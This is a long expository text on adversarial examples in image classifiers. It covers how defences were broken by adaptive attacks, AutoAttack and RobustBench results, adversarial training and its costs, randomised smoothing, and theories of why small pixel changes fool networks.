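Some of the original tests produced impossible results. In one, a defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The designers had taken the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found a chain of logarithms and exponentials that caused numerical errors, removed it, and cut accuracy at the usual budget from 57% to under 5%.

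One defence for handwritten digit classifiers compressed each image before classifying it. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy against attacks that changed 55 pixels, although changing 25 can make people read a different digit. They had made the adversarial examples on the undefended network and only then compressed them. When the gradient computation included the compression, the attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the classifier, about the same as for a network with no defence.

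Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they did not choose defenses for being easy to break, and they report on every one they selected. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) places the study in a longer cycle that began when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in 2017.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can build such attacks. At the time, the models broke many textbook-style defences but few of those in real research code.

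### The four attacks in AutoAttack

If every defence needs an expert to attack it, two published figures are hard to compare, because one may come from a better attacker. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues overestimated their defences. Their answer, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose:

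- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, aimed at the same nine classes.
- The Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

APGD is PGD with an automatically adjusted step size. With a budget of 8/255, its first steps are 16/255 long. If fewer than three quarters of the first 22 steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has stopped improving. It checks again at steps 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. This lets the attack explore the allowed region with long steps before refining the best result with shorter ones.

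The second loss guards against large logits. For a true class y, with z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest logits, it is

DLR = −(Z(x′, y) − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Z(x′, i)) / (z₁ − z₃)

For the cat photograph with logits of 4.0, 3.2 and 0.5, this gives −0.8/3.5, or about −0.23. If a defence multiplies all logits by 100, the label stays the same, but the probability of "cat" comes so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient all but vanishes. The DLR loss is still −0.23, because the factor of 100 cancels out. (The targeted version that AutoAttack uses has a slightly different denominator.)

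Changing the loss strengthens the attack more than adapting the step size does. Over 43 models, the most effective fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, and APGD, which adapts its step size, left 54.00% with the same loss. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

The table shows the percentage of images that each of five defended CIFAR-10 models still labels correctly under each attack. "All four" counts an image as correct only if none of the four attacks succeeds on it.

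| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Feature scattering | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 | 60.6 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
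| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the network with plain PGD training, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other. On other models, a single attack can greatly overestimate robustness. The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the accuracy of the Max-Mahalanobis model, whose logits, according to Tramèr and colleagues, tend to be near 0 for the predicted class and near −200 for the others. FAB fails completely on k-winners-take-all, while the Square Attack does best there because it needs no gradient. APGD with DLR is the most dependable of the four. Across 49 models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

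Under the full AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 models had lower accuracy than their original papers reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. Croce and Hein still call it a minimal test. Its computing budget is fixed, and if a defence breaks the gradient in a new way, the gradient attacks fail and only the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is left. Defences with random parts need a separate version that averages 20 gradients at each step. This version leaves out FAB because the images FAB produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label.

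### Corrections to a ranking

RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its table for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 has 99 entries. The table also gives each model's "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if somebody has found a stronger attack.

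ClusTR is near the bottom of the table, with 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2020) describes it as a way to make networks robust without generating adversarial examples. It trains them to group images of the same kind into clusters, on the theory that a cluster-based classifier will not change an image's label if the image is altered only within some radius. The ordinary network in the last row also has zero robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is higher, at 94.78%. Because ClusTR's robust accuracy is already zero, a stronger attack could not lower it, as one might for a model with a high score.

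*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), in second place, shows the opposite problem. It adds an operator to a network that has already had adversarial training. The operator uses each feature channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set to replace values close to the mean with the mean itself. It leaves other values unchanged. If the mean is 0 and the threshold is 0.2, a value of 0.15 becomes 0 and a value of 0.5 stays the same. The operator is meant to block small variations that carry little information but that an attacker could exploit.

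Inside the blocked band, the operator's derivative is zero. Amini and colleagues note that this hinders training, because most values lie near the mean, so they add the operator only after training. The zero derivative also hinders gradient-based attacks. Under AutoAttack, the modified network had an accuracy of 75.28%, a record at the time, compared with 73.71% for the original. APGD combined with BPDA reduced the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%.

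Two other entries in the table, a second MeanSparse model and Stable Neural ODE, show the same reversal. Stable Neural ODE adds a block governed by a differential equation whose solutions should settle at stable points. Its correction came from adversarial examples made on the original network and transferred to it.

| Modification | Original network | Modified, under AutoAttack | Modified, best known attack |
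|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

In each case an apparent gain turns into a loss. The first loss, 0.6 points, is too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, because the original network's 73.71% is only an upper bound, but the claimed improvement disappears. RobustBench has a column for flagging potentially unreliable AutoAttack results, and Stable Neural ODE is flagged there but neither MeanSparse model is.

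AutoAttack's figure matches the best known one for 83 of the 99 entries and differs by at most 0.13 points for another 11. The five models with larger gaps all have an unusual component: the three above, a mixture of two classifiers, and a model using k-winners-take-all, whose figure fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the Square Attack was run with 30 restarts. AutoAttack therefore seems to measure ordinary adversarially trained networks well but to be less reliable for new mechanisms, which most papers on defences propose. However, the figures that match may do so only because nobody has reported a better attack.

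### A defence, a broken attack and a second attempt

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. It makes several noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions and feeds them together into one network. Extra classifiers take input from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax first shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across layers is zero. Finally, it takes a middle-ranking score for each class, so that no single layer can decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

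The defence also seemed to have meaningful gradients, not masked ones. Optimising a blank image towards the class "cat" produced cat-like features, which researchers had seen before in robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found severe gradient masking. In one check, they retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found it only 60% of the time. They then trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test images at a budget of 8/255, adding one change to the attack at a time. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent.

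| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, computed on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaging over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Also more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop in measured robustness on CIFAR-10 came from computing the attack without CrossMax, then testing it with CrossMax restored. CrossMax had been obscuring the gradient, so most of its apparent protection came from making the attack's search harder.

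These figures correct an earlier version of the report, which had a bug that Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. Four stages could therefore add up to 32/255, and the code allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the budget. A successful attack proves that a defense failed only if the altered image stays within the threat model, which the images from this attack did not. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

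Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" under attacks that stay within the limit. The corrected results are compatible with that, since the defence scores 11% and an undefended network scores zero, but they are far below the original claim. They also show that gradients that look meaningful to people can still be poor guides for an attack.

### A simple problem that is still open

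Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this history to argue that research on attacks and defences will face greater difficulties. They call robustness to small pixel changes a "toy" problem, yet after a decade it remains largely unsolved, and many evaluations still lack rigour. Progress has been limited even though the problem is well suited to research. An attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong label, a norm limits how much the attacker can change the image, and gradients can be computed with respect to the pixels, so an automatic search finds stronger attacks than a person would.

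Much of the field has since moved to language models, where Rando and colleagues argue that none of this holds. Judging whether an answer is harmful is subjective, and the judge is often another language model that is itself open to attack. There is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Text consists of separate symbols, which makes gradients much less useful, and skilled people still found stronger attacks than automatic methods did. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat an earlier test. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of such work may bring no meaningful progress.

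The RobustBench figures support the first half of this argument, that the toy problem is unsolved. The best network whose score no stronger attack has lowered still misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under changes of up to 8/255. But it scores 73.71%, while the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 scores 44.04% in the same table. Researchers could recognise that gain as real because they had a fixed budget and a common set of attacks. Rando and colleagues complain that work on language models has neither.

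## What training a classifier against attacks gains and costs

Almost every network with a high score in RobustBench got it through adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. The method takes a great deal of computation, and the network loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

### Learning from the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

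minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training images. The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is the training. At each step, the algorithm runs PGD on a batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to θ, and updates θ.

Suppose a classifier adds up two features with values 1 and 0.1, each with a weight of 1, and a positive score means the correct class. The score is 1.1 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.29. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and −0.1, which reduces the score to 0.7 and raises the loss to 0.40. In ordinary training, a step on the original values with a learning rate of 1 raises the weights to 1.25 and 1.02. In adversarial training, the same step on the attacked values raises the first weight to 1.27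 but lowers the second to 0.97, because the attack reverses the second feature's sign.

Each weight update in adversarial training treats the attacked image as fixed, although the best attack changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the attack finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

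Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large enough network. Networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Each training step takes nine times as much computation with a ten-step attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

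### More images, more robustness

The table follows the progress on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using the best known attack on each network listed by RobustBench.

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
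| 2020 | Extra photographs, larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES adds to the loss on the clean image a penalty, scaled by a factor β, for any difference between the network's predictions before and after the attack. Most later gains in accuracy under attack came with more training images. RobustBench lists one 2024 method at 57.09% without synthetic images and at 67.73% with 20 million, even though the network trained with synthetic images has fewer layers.

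Wu, Song and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), training the same vision transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and generated images. With CIFAR-10 alone, its accuracy was 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training images were generated, accuracy rose to 94.4% on clean images and 73.8% under the attack.

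Schmidt and colleagues had given a theoretical reason in 2018. In their simplest model, one example can be enough to train an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. For example, the typical image of one class might have 10,000 values of +1 and that of the other class 10,000 values of −1, with each real image adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every value. A classifier that uses one example as its weights labels almost every new image correctly, because the noise largely cancels in the weighted sum. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 exploits the noise in all the weights and lowers the average sum from 10,000 to about −10,000. If the weights are an average of 25 examples, their noise is five times smaller, and the same attack leaves the sum at about 4,000.

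Too little data also causes robust overfitting. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the training algorithm first reduces its step size, then falls significantly as training continues.

The CIFAR-10 table in RobustBench has no entry later than 2024. In their own evaluation, Wu and colleagues report a higher figure, 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy, for a larger transformer trained for 10,000 passes. On CIFAR-100, the top entry in RobustBench reaches only 42.66% under attack and 75.22% on clean images.

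For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, half as large, and RobustBench tests on 5,000 images, as *MIMIR* (2023) notes. Robust accuracy also depends on the choice of network. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained models on 1,000 images, and robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for Swin-L, a transformer. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that even a minor change, replacing the layer that cuts the picture into patches with a short stack of convolutions, has a significant effect.

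The best ImageNet result found with AutoAttack comes from training on far more data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy for a very large vision transformer trained on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection. To reduce computation, they first trained it on 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels a side, about a seventh of the usual area, and then on far fewer at full size. The published paper reports an improvement of 11.4 points over the previous record.

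### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more of everything would solve CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional design, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss to a formula borrowed from work on language models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the images, measured by FID. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when those statistics match.

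The fit implied that a hundred times more computation should be used to train a network about nine times larger on a dataset about eleven times larger. It also implied that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger model. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached the 73.71% in the table.

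The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or an estimated 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The best network in the study used just over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of about a billion in computation, and to an image quality no generator had reached. Two versions of the formula gave similar values for E, but both were fitted to one family of networks. Small errors in the fitted exponents could change the 90% figure considerably, so it is best read as a sign that returns diminish steeply.

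### Attacked images that no longer show their label

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if the attacks had changed the true class of some images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 to judge the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions too.

On average, people were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. Assuming they would also get right the 7,371 images that the network got right, they score 90.46% on the whole test set, close to the predicted ceiling. This means they correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they judged. Given the 25% drop, they must also have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so part of the roughly 10% they got wrong on the whole test set comes from CIFAR-10's tiny, blurred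 pictures and not from the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had changed the picture into a recognisable object of another class. One picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. Other invalid images had become too ambiguous to name.

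Other researchers had already fooled people with small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs. This test found changed labels at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, but the test was small and the judges knew what the study was about. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both figures had to rise, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's errors. A gap of 17 points remains between the network and people, which changed labels cannot explain.

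### The price in clean accuracy

Robustness papers rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for the 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. The table gives averages in per cent and the shortfall in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Ranking | Clean | Robust | Behind the same or a similar design | Behind exactly the same design | Behind the best ordinary model |
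|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |

Comparing a classifier trained against attacks with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to that training, because the best ordinary model usually has a stronger design as well. When the ordinary model uses the same or a related network, the loss is 3.5 to 17.5 points on clean images. Of these 184 comparisons, 94 use a related network because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. On CIFAR-100, only ten models have an exact match, and they score an average of 14 points lower than their matches.

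As Goodfellow argued, whether robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong. On the ImageNet averages, the robust network then makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 15% of images are attacks. The break-even point is about 1.5% for the best CIFAR-10 network compared with the ordinary one in RobustBench, because the extra data also raised the best network's clean accuracy.

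Some designs are meant to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. Two RobustBench entries combine a robust network with an ordinary one and reach 95.2% clean accuracy and 68% to 70% robust accuracy. The TRADES penalty, weighted by β, is another way to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but in Wu and colleagues' tests, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% without improving robustness.

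### Is the price unavoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the trade-off is inherent and would remain even with unlimited data. Their example has one strong feature, which usually gives the right class, and many weak ones that each lean slightly towards it. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the true class and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can change every mean to −0.03, which makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because the feature's value is +1 or −1 and a shift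 of 0.06 can't change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The proof depends on classes that overlap once the attacker has moved them. Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020) that real image classes don't overlap in this way. In the datasets they measured, images of different classes were more than twice the usual attack budget apart. If that holds for every image, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest image is both perfectly accurate and robust, because no allowed change can bring an image closer to another class than to its own. They attributed the observed trade-off to training methods that don't make the network's output smooth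 enough around each image, or that generalise badly from the training set.

They show that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 photographs. The training image closest to a new photograph, measured pixel by pixel, often shows a different kind of object. The distances also cover only images in the datasets, and an attacker can make other images. The 727 invalid pictures suggest that a small part of the trade-off is inherent at 8/255, at least by people's judgement. But the experiments with synthetic data support Yang and colleagues on the larger part. If the trade-off were mostly inherent, more data should not have raised both clean and robust accuracy by 17 points.

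### Protection against one kind of change

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets a single pixel value change by 128 steps, compared with 8 under the usual L∞ budget, so training only on L∞ changes doesn't include changes that large.

Defending against the two kinds of attack can also require different weights. For a linear classifier, an L∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and an L1 attack lowers it by ε times the largest absolute weight. With weights of (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum and the largest weight are both 1. With (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is 2 and the largest weight is 0.5. No choice is best for both attacks, because concentrating the weights limits the effect of many small changes (L∞), while spreading them out limits the effect of one large change (L1).

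Mądry and colleagues found that their digit network, trained against L∞ changes, seemed to resist L2 changes as large as 4.5. The Square Attack later showed that weak gradients had only made it look resistant. Protection can still partly carry over to other norms. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network scores 70.4% under L2 attacks and 46.7% under L1 attacks, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports a gain of 14.2 points over the previous L2 record. The scores use different budgets, so comparing them is little help in judging which attack is hardest. A network can also be trained against several norms at once. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests a network trained on L∞, L2 and L1 changes alongside others trained on a single norm.

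Reznik and colleagues also tested robust models on pictures that don't start from a photograph. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one robust ImageNet model confidently put in one class and a second model in another. They made 1,008 of these and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The four models used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two models always disagree and only one can match the person, so this result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. The results for 17 other robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

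### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019, provides one for any classifier f. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs f on each and returns the most common label. If f gives the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change with an L2 size below

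R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the image is changed. Changing the image moves its whole cloud of noisy copies. If 90% of the cloud lies on the near side of the boundary, the centre is 1.28 standard deviations away from it, and the image has to move that distance, 0.32, before the top label loses its majority.

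Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the defender estimates a lower bound from samples, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which limits the radius R to about 3.8σ. Each copy takes another run of the network. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image, and σ = 0.25 is a standard deviation of about 64 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

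The guarantee is also much weaker for L∞ attacks. An L∞ change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of 1.74, over five times the example's radius of 0.32. That radius covers L∞ changes of only about 1.5/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2/255 on an image with 150,528 values.

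## Why small changes fool these models

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but doesn't explain why ordinary ones are so fragile. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in rare, scattered pockets. Later researchers attributed them to the networks' near-linear behaviour, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, patterns in the data that people can't see, or the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. Each explanation makes testable predictions about which changes work, how large they must be or whether they fool other models.

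### Linearity

According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, networks are fragile because they are nearly linear, so many tiny changes along the gradient add up to a large change in the logits. If so, the gradient at the original image should be enough to find an adversarial example. The FGSM results support this only partly. One step against an undefended network usually produces a wrong label, but rarely the one the attacker chose, so the networks are usually not linear enough for a single step to reach a particular class.

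A linear model isn't always fragile. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a counterexample in which each image is either all black (every value near −1) or all white (every value near +1), with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier that averages the pixels withstands any L∞ change of up to 0.9, because the difference between the classes adds up over the 3,072 values just as the attack does.

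Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18, a much less linear model, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after one pass through the training set, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

Linearity explains how small changes accumulate, but not which directions a network is sensitive to or why separately trained networks are often sensitive to the same ones.

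### High-dimensional geometry

A second explanation does not depend on the model. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied artificial data in which the classes lie on concentric spheres. They proved that any classifier's error rate on this data limits how far the average point can be from the nearest error. The networks they trained came close to that limit.

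The limit is tight because almost all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to any given equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points if they form a single round cap, but even then the cap's edge is only about 2.33/√n from the equator. In 3,072 dimensions this distance is 0.04, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. With an error rate of one in a million, the edge is still only 0.09 from the equator.

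*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class takes up enough of the sphere, nearly every point in it lies close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. A theorem cited in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) extends the argument to pixel values between 0 and 1, and even to perfect classifiers, provided the density of each class stays below a fixed bound.

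Photographs probably break that condition. If the pictures in one class used only half the range of each of 3,072 values, they would fill only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the space, so their density would be extremely high. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

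Having many input dimensions does not by itself make a classifier easy to fool. If someone enlarges a picture by repeating every pixel four times, a classifier that first averages the copies is exactly as robust to L∞ changes as the original classifier was on the original picture. On CIFAR-10, better training and more data have made networks far more robust without changing the number of pixels.

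*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) assumes that real images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A network can classify points on this surface well and points just off it badly, because it has seen no examples there. Suppose each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is −1 or +1 and gives the class, and x₂ is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ makes no mistakes on this data, and nothing in the data would reduce the weight of 100. Yet an attacker can change a positive prediction to a negative one by lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.01.

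### Training on mislabelled images

In the two-value example, the attacker changes something that has no connection with the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that attacks change patterns that really do help to identify it. For them, a feature is any number f(x) computed from the image. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

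E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still does so after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make:

E[min y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both features predict the class equally well, but an attacker who can shift each by 0.2 can move B's average in one class to its average in the other, while barely affecting A. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so the network learns to use both.

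To test whether real images contain such non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, and use a targeted attack to make the network give the image that label. The change is too small for a person to notice.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class, so that a picture of a dog may now carry the label "cat".
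4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test it on normal images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule that, for example, turned every dog into a "frog". The table gives the new network's accuracy on normal test images, for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
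|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, although its figures are the lowest. A network that had learned from the visible objects would label every dog a frog and get almost every normal test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also occurs in unaltered pictures of the right class.

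This result also rules out the two-value example as a complete explanation. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes such features as "contaminated" because they combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless part. A network trained on the altered images would connect the useful part with the wrong label and fail on normal images, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

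A companion experiment has weaker support. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build images that contain mainly the features this network relies on. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that the fragility comes from the data rather than the training method. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At a budget of 8/255, they got a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the "robust" images still contain non-robust features.

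### Replies and later tests

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on the work. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments, with no failed attempts. The disagreement was over what the results mean.

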